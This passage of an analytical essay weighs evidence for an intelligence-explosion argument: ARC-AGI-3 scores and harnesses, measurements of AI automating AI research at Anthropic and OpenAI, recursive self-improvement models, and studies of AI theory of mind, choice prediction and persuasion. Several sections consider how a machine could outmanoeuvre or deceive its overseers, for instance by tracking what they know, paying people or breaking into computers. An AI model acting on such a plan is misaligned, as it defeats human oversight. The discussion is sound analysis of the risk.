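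Even a minimal harness determines what a model can remember, though. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised the official harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's response that harnesses made for the benchmark are off limits, but general settings available to every customer are fair.

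ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The gap was widest at low reasoning effort, where Astra scored 17.5% in the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard score therefore partly measures how well Astra writes down what it will need later.

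Which score to use depends on the comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 62.7% should be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since both used the standard harness. For a comparison with people, 99.9% seems fairer, because the human testers also remembered their thinking from the previous move.

OpenAI claimed at the launch that Astra had saturated the benchmark. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggesting that people might look back on this as the time AGI was created, and that "it might be about this model". The foundation called the result a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most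 of the world.

Astra's efficiency also depends on what is counted. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But its best run cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Action counts also leave out any practice a model had before the test, which is central to Chollet's definition.

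The foundation believes this practice has already distorted the older tests. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 differ more from the public ones, so this kind of practice should help less. But its best score rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months, and it's impossible to tell from the scores alone how much of that came from training on games of the same general kind.

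### Reaching the answer as people do

A correct grid doesn't show how the solver found it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule as well as give the answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier tasks built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Members of the team sorted the models' rules, and rules people had given in an earlier study, into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations some other way, and those that were wrong.

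In one task, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and a person described the rule that way. Claude instead took the numbers that stood for the colours, found the least frequent ones, sorted them and chose the second smallest. This gave the correct answer, but the numbers are arbitrary labels. If green were coded as 9 instead of 3, Claude's method could give a different answer even though the pattern was the same.

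When the models received the grids as text and could run computer code, o3 got 75.6% of the answers right, slightly more than people, who got 73%. About 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. When the models saw pictures instead, only 29.2% of o3's answers were right, but 40.0% of its rules captured the intended idea. It often understood the task but failed to draw the correct grid. Accuracy can therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's grasp of a rule.

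The comparison with people is less certain than it looks from the figures. The team could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those were unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw pictures while the models that did well saw numbers, and nobody has tested whether people given numbers would take similar shortcuts. A model may also not have used its stated rule to find its answer, although the rule matched the answer in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

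*PotARCin*, the 2026 follow-up, replaced judgements about wording with further tests of the same rule. In the task with the grey cells, a solver that had grasped the rule should be able to do five more things:

- write a program that applies it;
- tell correct examples from incorrect ones;
- invent a new example;
- repair a faulty one;
- work backwards from the coloured rows to the grey cells.

Five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of 400 ARC-AGI-1 tasks by the usual test. They passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58% of the tasks. On 50 newly written tasks, no model scored above 8%.

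Some of the drop is arithmetic, since a solver that passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time passes all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradicted rules they had written down correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer on another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. That low figure is unsurprising, because a wrong answer can rarely agree with a correct program. The fact that such cases occurred is more informative, since a person who can write out a rule in full would not be expected to misapply it. But nobody gave the five tests to ordinary people, so how much better they would do is a guess. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, and all are older than Astra.

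Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new tasks, each with ten test grids, and gave them to models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. The best model got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the tasks. Internally, the models grouped tasks mainly by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them, rather than by the categories people had used, such as "inside and outside". The models seem to form general ideas, although these differ from the ones the designers had in mind.

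### What a high score supports

For step one of the argument, a near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score is good evidence that a machine can learn small, unfamiliar games at least as well as ordinary people. This is the level Chalmers calls "AI", which matches an average human, but only for one ability. The test can't show that a machine is far beyond the best human, because the baseline is a typical successful player and the score is capped at 100%.

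The score is weaker evidence for the later steps. Exploration and planning would be useful for designing AI or outmanoeuvring people, but AI research has no clear winning point, and the games don't test persuasion. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests of this sort may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 is broader than the earlier puzzles, but the same worry applies because it is still a set of grid games.

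Human-like reasoning matters less to the argument than it may seem. Step two requires better AI designs and step three requires moves that work, however the machine arrives at them. Astra's notes on the games used a kind of algebraic shorthand for objects and plans. When a third harness let it run code, it built a maze solver for one game and then added programs for combat and for moving guards. Few people would play this way, but a defender of the argument can reply that an opponent with an unfamiliar method may be harder to beat.

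The critic's objection is stronger if the unfamiliar method is also fragile. Claude's rule about the second smallest number could fail if someone changed the labels, and a machine that relied on many such rules might do well on tests but badly against people who changed the situation on purpose. Grouping tasks by what happens to the objects also differs from what the designers intended, but there is no obvious reason it would fail in the same way. Studies of machine reasoning bear on the argument only if they measure how often a model's rules still work when circumstances change, and give people the same test.

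## Skill at designing AI, as measured in AI research

Step two of the argument requires AI design skill, which the ARC-AGI puzzles and games don't measure. AI companies have more direct evidence, because they now use their own models to help build the next ones. But AI design skill is itself a name for several abilities. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster if its training data came in a different order. To find out, she has to do five things:

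- write the code that reorders the data and trains the model;
- make the training run fast enough to be affordable;
- choose which of the many possible orderings to try first;
- judge whether a small improvement is real and would still appear in a larger model;
- obtain the computing power to run the experiments.

Coding skill, judgement about which experiments to run, and computing power can each improve while the others stay the same. A system that writes perfect code can use it on a pointless experiment, and a researcher with excellent judgement can spend months waiting for chips. The three are somewhat connected, because faster code and better judgement both leave more computing power for other experiments. Computing power is the least like a mental ability, because it depends on money, factories and power stations.

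Most of the measurements come from OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reporting on their own models. Both companies have reasons to want investors to think their models are good at this work.

### Writing code and speeding up training

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This is the share of lines going into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

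The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity over quality. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also urges caution because work other than coding can be a bottleneck. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and half reading, thinking and talking, and each piece of code still needs as much of the other work as before, even instant coding could only double their output. For instant coding to increase their output eightfold, they would have to have spent seven-eighths of their time coding.

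More likely, much of the extra code is for tasks people would once have skipped. Anthropic says this happens, and mentions exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs. Kwa says his conclusion is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

Anthropic tests the second ability, speeding up training, on each new Claude model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

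This is strong evidence of progress at one kind of task, since the starting code and the checks stayed the same. It doesn't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times as fast. As Anthropic points out, the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from the real code. The test also gives Claude a fixed goal and a clock, while much of research is deciding what the goal should be.

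### Choosing experiments and judging results

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could design its own experiments. It gave an open problem to a team of Claude agents, which are models that work on a task by themselves and run code as they go. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

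The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents had about ten times as many hours as the two people, assuming a 40-hour working week, though a defender of the argument can fairly answer that machines will have this advantage in practice too.

Anthropic also tested Claude on smaller research choices. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether Claude's step or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

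Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had done badly, so the researcher was easier than usual for Claude to beat. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Nobody has reported how common each kind of moment is. If every decision were one of these two kinds and these rates held, Claude would choose better than the researchers overall only if the researchers did badly in more than about two-thirds of their decisions. The test is more useful for comparing models with each other than with people.

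OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents by six phases of AI research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August 2026, agents did more of every kind of work, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of what they wrote. This is weak evidence that people still make the important choices, because an agent can write ten thousand lines of code to carry out a decision that fits in one sentence.

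The clearest evidence of a gap comes from a study done outside the companies, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

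Two papers are a small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Still, this test is closer to real research than a timed test is, because the agents had to satisfy experts instead of an automatic check. It shows that an AI can have all the coding skill a project needs and still not produce research that experts accept.

Anthropic agrees that people are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. It doubts that this would slow progress much, because ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is good at that kind of work. This argument seems reasonable for the next few years of progress along the present path. It is a weaker argument for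 an intelligence explosion, which may need more than one idea as important as the Transformer.

### Measures of the whole process

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced what the company calls its R&D Automation Index. (R&D is research and development.) As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI:

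| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, without AI |
| AL3 | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4 | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI works with no person involved |

Anthropic estimated from records such as Slack messages that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Newspapers reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, using the name of AL4, which doesn't mean that Claude sets the direction. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk.

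A share of the work is also different from a gain in speed. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, the system writes code and runs experiments, but people choose the tasks. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, a more capable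 system that would still work under human supervision, by March 2028.

OpenAI also reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Assuming an eight-hour workday, this is about 25 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Time an agent spends on a failed idea counts as much as time spent on a successful one.

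### How much faster research has become

None of these figures directly measures how quickly AI is improving. Anthropic addressed that in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report published with the model in September 2026, and found no sustained twofold acceleration. In the card, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi.

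Six weeks later, METR published a higher estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. This assessment is the nearest thing to an outside check on the company's own figures. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause, and thought that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

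The two findings conflict less than they seem to. METR's interval includes both 1.5 and 2, and its data included unreleased models that finished training as late as September or October. According to thezvi, adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Twofold acceleration may therefore have begun around the time Anthropic reported seeing none that lasted.

The estimate may also be too high. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, not to "messy" ones that are harder to define. METR also said that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look faster.

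Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that details of what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

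Anthropic's staff give much larger figures for their own productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees, the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By the time of METR's study, people using the most capable internal model thought, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive. But in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

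But the staff could be right about themselves even if research as a whole isn't going 12 times as fast. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the work as a whole goes 1.85 times as fast, which is close to what METR measured. That split is hypothetical, but it shows that a very large improvement in some parts of AI design skill is compatible with a modest one overall.

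### The feedback condition

Research that goes twice as fast isn't yet an intelligence explosion. A company that hired many more good researchers would also speed up, and then continue at the new pace. For an explosion, each improvement in AI has to speed up the next one by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding it. Cunningham and colleagues take up this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026). ("Recursive self-improvement", or RSI, is the name AI companies use for AI that builds its own successors.)

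A simple version of the condition needs only two numbers. Suppose that each time AI software doubles in capability, the effective research effort is multiplied by $2^a$, because the researchers have better AI to work with. Suppose also that the next doubling takes $2^b$ times as much effort as the last, because the easier discoveries are gone. If $T_n$ is the time that the $n$th doubling takes, then

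$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = 2^{\,b-a}.$$

Each doubling is quicker than the last if $a$ is greater than $b$. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take:

| | 2nd doubling | 3rd doubling | 4th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| $a = 1$, $b = 1$ | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| $a = 0.5$, $b = 1$ | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |

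Only the first row describes an explosion. In the third, progress slows down even though each generation of AI contributes more to AI development than the last. Thorstad's evidence that ideas become harder to find supports the claim that $b$ is greater than zero. To predict which row we are in, we would also need to know $a$.

The value of $a$ depends on all the parts of AI design skill together. If AI doubles the speed of coding but experiments still wait for chips or for a person's decision, effective research effort increases by much less than a factor of two. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks, and it says computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated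 reviewer can take over some of that work. A retrospective test found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chat service.

METR's figure of 1.9 can't show which row is right, because it compares two periods, and research could be faster now than it was a year ago under any of the three rows. METR did report that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. His "naive extrapolation" is that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. That would require $a$ to stay high even when the remaining work is mostly choosing experiments, judging results and waiting for chips. This is possible, since the models have been improving at the first two, but there is little published evidence on it.

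### From coder to superintelligence

Many versions of the argument go directly from research skill to superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, divides this progression into four milestones. The last column of the table shows what each one adds.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding of an AI company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply | Writing code and speeding up training |
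| Superhuman AI researcher | All the mental work of the best AI researchers | Choosing experiments and judging results |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | The same work, but far better than any person | A much larger lead |
| Superintelligence | Virtually every mental task, far better than any person | Modelling people, language, forecasting and everything else |

This removes the equivocation from step two, because each milestone specifies what the AI is good at. It also makes gaps in the evidence easier to see. Claude's share of merged code and its training speed-ups relate to the first milestone. The tests of research judgement relate to the second, for which the evidence is mixed. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

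In an April 2026 update to their timelines, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, was doubling every four to four and a half months. Anthropic gives a figure of about four months. The tasks are mostly software tasks, so this trend is better evidence about the superhuman coder than about the later milestones. In November, thezvi judged that METR's finding put progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. That comparison is about the speed of AI research, so it also provides little evidence about the last milestone.

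The final step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, needs a different kind of argument. *AI 2027* estimates how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divides by how much AI speeds up the research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would need 50 years for this step and that the AI makes research 250 times as fast. The step then takes about ten weeks. But if two of those 50 years are spent watching how people respond to a new kind of machine, which can't be sped up, the step takes about two years and ten weeks. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much of the work can't be sped up.

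The premise is Chalmers's link from G, here skill at designing AI, to every other capacity H that matters. Bostrom's bootstrapping argument gives a reason to believe it. Anthropic expects systems that can automate AI research to have skills that transfer to the rest of science, but it gives no measurement to support this. Even if Anthropic is right, being good at science is different from being good at modelling people.

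Anthropic's one piece of evidence about other abilities is that models used to fail at explaining why a joke is funny and at theory of mind (roughly, modelling people), and then became good at both. The company suggests that research judgement may follow the same course. These gains give some support to the view that AI systems will eventually acquire every ability, but they came while people were still directing the research. They don't show that an AI which became superhuman at research first could then produce the other abilities quickly.

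Anthropic itself doubts that everything would speed up together. It writes that even a system that improved itself without human help couldn't learn what a drug does over decades of use or "turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend". The second limit would make the last milestone harder to reach if the machine needs people's trust.

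## Modelling people, from predicting choices to changing minds

"Modelling people" covers at least three skills: attributing beliefs and intentions to others, predicting what they will choose, and persuading them. These often go together in people, but each can exist without the others. A supermarket can predict that umbrella sales will rise when it rains without considering what customers believe. A novelist may know exactly what her characters think and still be unable to persuade the people around her. A leaflet can change the mind of someone its author never thought about.

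To outmanoeuvre people, as step three requires, a machine needs prediction most, because its moves have to work even after people respond to them. If it relies on deception, it also needs attribution, to keep track of what its overseers know and what would make them suspicious. Persuasion is useful but optional, since a machine without Bostrom's superpower of social manipulation might still pay people, break into computers or act before anybody noticed. Evidence that AI is persuasive therefore supports the view that AI could carry out step three through persuasion. It counts as evidence for the other methods only if the AI persuades people by understanding them.

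### Attributing beliefs

Psychologists call the ability to track other people's mental states "theory of mind". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard test, the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. A child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone then moves the object, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. A child who names the new place is reporting what she herself knows. To answer correctly, she has to keep the character's belief separate from the facts.

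The classic stories and their answers are probably in language models' training data. For a study published in 2024, Michal Kosinski therefore had a research assistant, who did not know the hypothesis, write forty new ones. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In 2023, Tomer Ullman had instead made small changes to the stories. In one of them, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original task but failed many variations like this one, in which the character no longer had a false belief.

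A rule such as "people believe the label" gives the right answer for the first bag and the wrong answer for the second. The arbitrary rule about colour codes that Claude used to solve the ARC-type puzzles has the same weakness. But GPT-3.5 was older and weaker than GPT-4, so the two studies don't contradict each other, and neither is good evidence about the models of 2026.

Newer models, including Anthropic's, seem to do much better when asked directly. An article in *Frontiers in Human Neuroscience* (2026), cited in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), reports that models reach adult human performance on higher-order tasks, which ask what one person thinks another believes.

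It is less clear that models use this knowledge when nobody asks for it. *SimpleToM* (2024), cited in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), reports a gap between inferring a mental state explicitly and applying it implicitly. A model with this gap might correctly say that a colleague hasn't seen the new timetable, but still expect her to arrive at the new time. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* uses behavioural tests and reports deficits in how models represent their own mental states.

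Tests of behaviour are more relevant to step three. In a false-belief test, the reader gets a story containing every fact they need, followed by a question about a character's belief. A machine trying to deceive its overseers would have to notice for itself that a belief mattered, and work out what they believed from scattered and incomplete evidence.

### Centaur and the prediction of choices

The most ambitious attempt at prediction is a model called Centaur. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain text, covering more than ten million choices by 60,092 participants. In many of the experiments, people choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs they have to learn, such as two slot machines that pay out at different rates. Binz and colleagues then added a small set of parameters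 to Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained them to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far.

They used 90% of the participants for training and kept the rest for testing. The measure was the negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of choices, and $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the choice that the person actually made on turn $t$. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives the right choice a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one that gives it 64% scores about 0.44. The table converts the average scores back into probabilities:

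| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | No comparison |

The first row shows that Centaur learned something about people in general, beyond the habits of the participants it was trained on. In the other rows, both the participants and the experiments were new. The experiment in the second row replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, which made little difference to Centaur's performance.

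The last two rows are less impressive than they look. With three options, the specialised model did only slightly better than guessing, so it was easy to beat. The logic questions were based on the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. If the experiment kept all five, Centaur's 19% is no better than giving each answer an equal chance. The extra training made Centaur's predictions better than Llama's, but they may still be poor.

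The result closest to modelling an opponent comes from a study in which participants predicted other players' moves in four economic games. Simulating a participant, Centaur correctly predicted the moves of human players 64% of the time, but those of artificial players with matched statistics only 35% of the time. The human participants had shown the same pattern. So Centaur seems to have learned something specific to human behaviour.

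### Fitting choices and understanding them

Several psychologists deny that Centaur explains anything about the mind. Bowers and colleagues (2025) write in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that "successful prediction does not imply successful explanation." Their tests found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

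Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that the method could fit almost any behaviour with some regularity, including behaviour that no person would show, such as learning to repeat actions that bring no reward. A theory of human thought should rule out such behaviour. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur performs only one task, completing stories about people in experiments, rather than 160.

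Model size doesn't seem to matter much for predicting people's choices. On a test of how people weigh losses against gains, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports a score of 0.54 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, against 0.51 for Centaur, which has 70 billion. If a model that small can do nearly as well, success at predicting such choices is poor evidence of high intelligence in any broad sense.

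These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they matter less for step three. A machine that correctly predicts what its overseers will do doesn't need to explain why they do it. But its predictions must also hold in unfamiliar circumstances, and an explanation would help with that.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this by altering the text that Centaur reads. In the four tasks where it fits people best, they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models did on all four. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

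The false instruction is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The rest of the text showed that the person was plainly not answering "J" every time, so a good predictor should have ignored the instruction. In a more informative test, with everything except the choices deleted, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. Some of its success must therefore come from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as people's tendency to repeat themselves. But it did better with the full text, so it was using the other information too.

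*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole series of human-like choices. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the two rates swap after 50 turns. A person notices after a while and changes machines once. A program that predicts the person will repeat their last choice will be wrong only once after the first turn. But if the program plays by itself, repeating its own last choice, it will never change machines.

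Centaur had a milder form of this problem. In a similar task, it predicted a simple learning program's choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, its switch to the better machine was weaker, and in some runs it never switched. On the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which players have to notice that a hidden rule has changed, it made far more errors than people do. Binz and colleagues had found human-like behaviour when Centaur played a different slot-machine game by itself. Namazova and colleagues partly disagreed, because they found that, unlike people, it did not explore more when it had more turns left.

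To outmanoeuvre someone, a machine has to plan several moves ahead, before seeing any replies. Even if it predicts each choice with 64% accuracy, it has only about an 11% chance of predicting a series of five correctly. It may not need to predict the exact series if most of the likely ones lead to the same result. But if its model of the opponent doesn't account for a change of course, its plans will fail when the opponent makes one.

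Most participants in these experiments also had no reason to make themselves hard to predict, whereas people trying to stop a machine would. The machine might also have to deal with one particular official rather than the average person. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) addresses part of this problem by training a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another.

### What makes AI persuasive

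*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of AI persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement with a political opinion before and after. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the average version of the AI moved people 9.4 percentage points towards its side. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

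The trial also tested what made the models persuasive, including personalisation, which means fitting the argument to the listener. In some conversations, the model knew the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In others, the team had trained the model on personal details such as age and party, or had used those details to train a second model that picked the best reply. Overall, personalisation added 0.43 points, and none of these methods added more than 1 point in any of the studies.

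Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked better, adding 2.29 points to the effect of simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points, so the effect of personalisation was about equal to the gain associated with one and a half more claims. Two strategies that depend heavily on the listener did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which encourages people to talk about their experiences.

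Persuasive success is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the individual it is talking to. Someone who knows a lot about pensions and types very fast might change many people's minds without thinking much about each person.

It is still some evidence, because even without personal details, a model could read and respond to the person's replies. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict how far each possible reply would change the listener's mind, then sent the one predicted to change it most. This added 2.32 points for models with publicly available weights, but only 0.63 for those from the leading companies. Choosing replies this way is a form of modelling people, although it may mostly capture what works on anybody.

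### AI against expert persuaders

The 2025 trial did not include human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) added them in four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments measured opinions on British policy. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

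| Persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then had about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they moved opinion by 9.7 points, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead in the same experiment.

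The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the team restricted it to roughly their message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, it did about as well as the debaters, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better. The number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

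This supports the view that the AI wins by supplying more information, but doesn't prove it, because a limit of about 50 words also leaves less room for explaining a point or answering an objection. The number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well across groups of people and versions of the AI, but the team counted the claims rather than randomly assigning how many were made.

Even the slowed-down AI matched some of the best debaters in the world. It may have understood its listeners as well as the debaters did, or understanding the listener may matter little in a short written conversation with a stranger. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, the listener's values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

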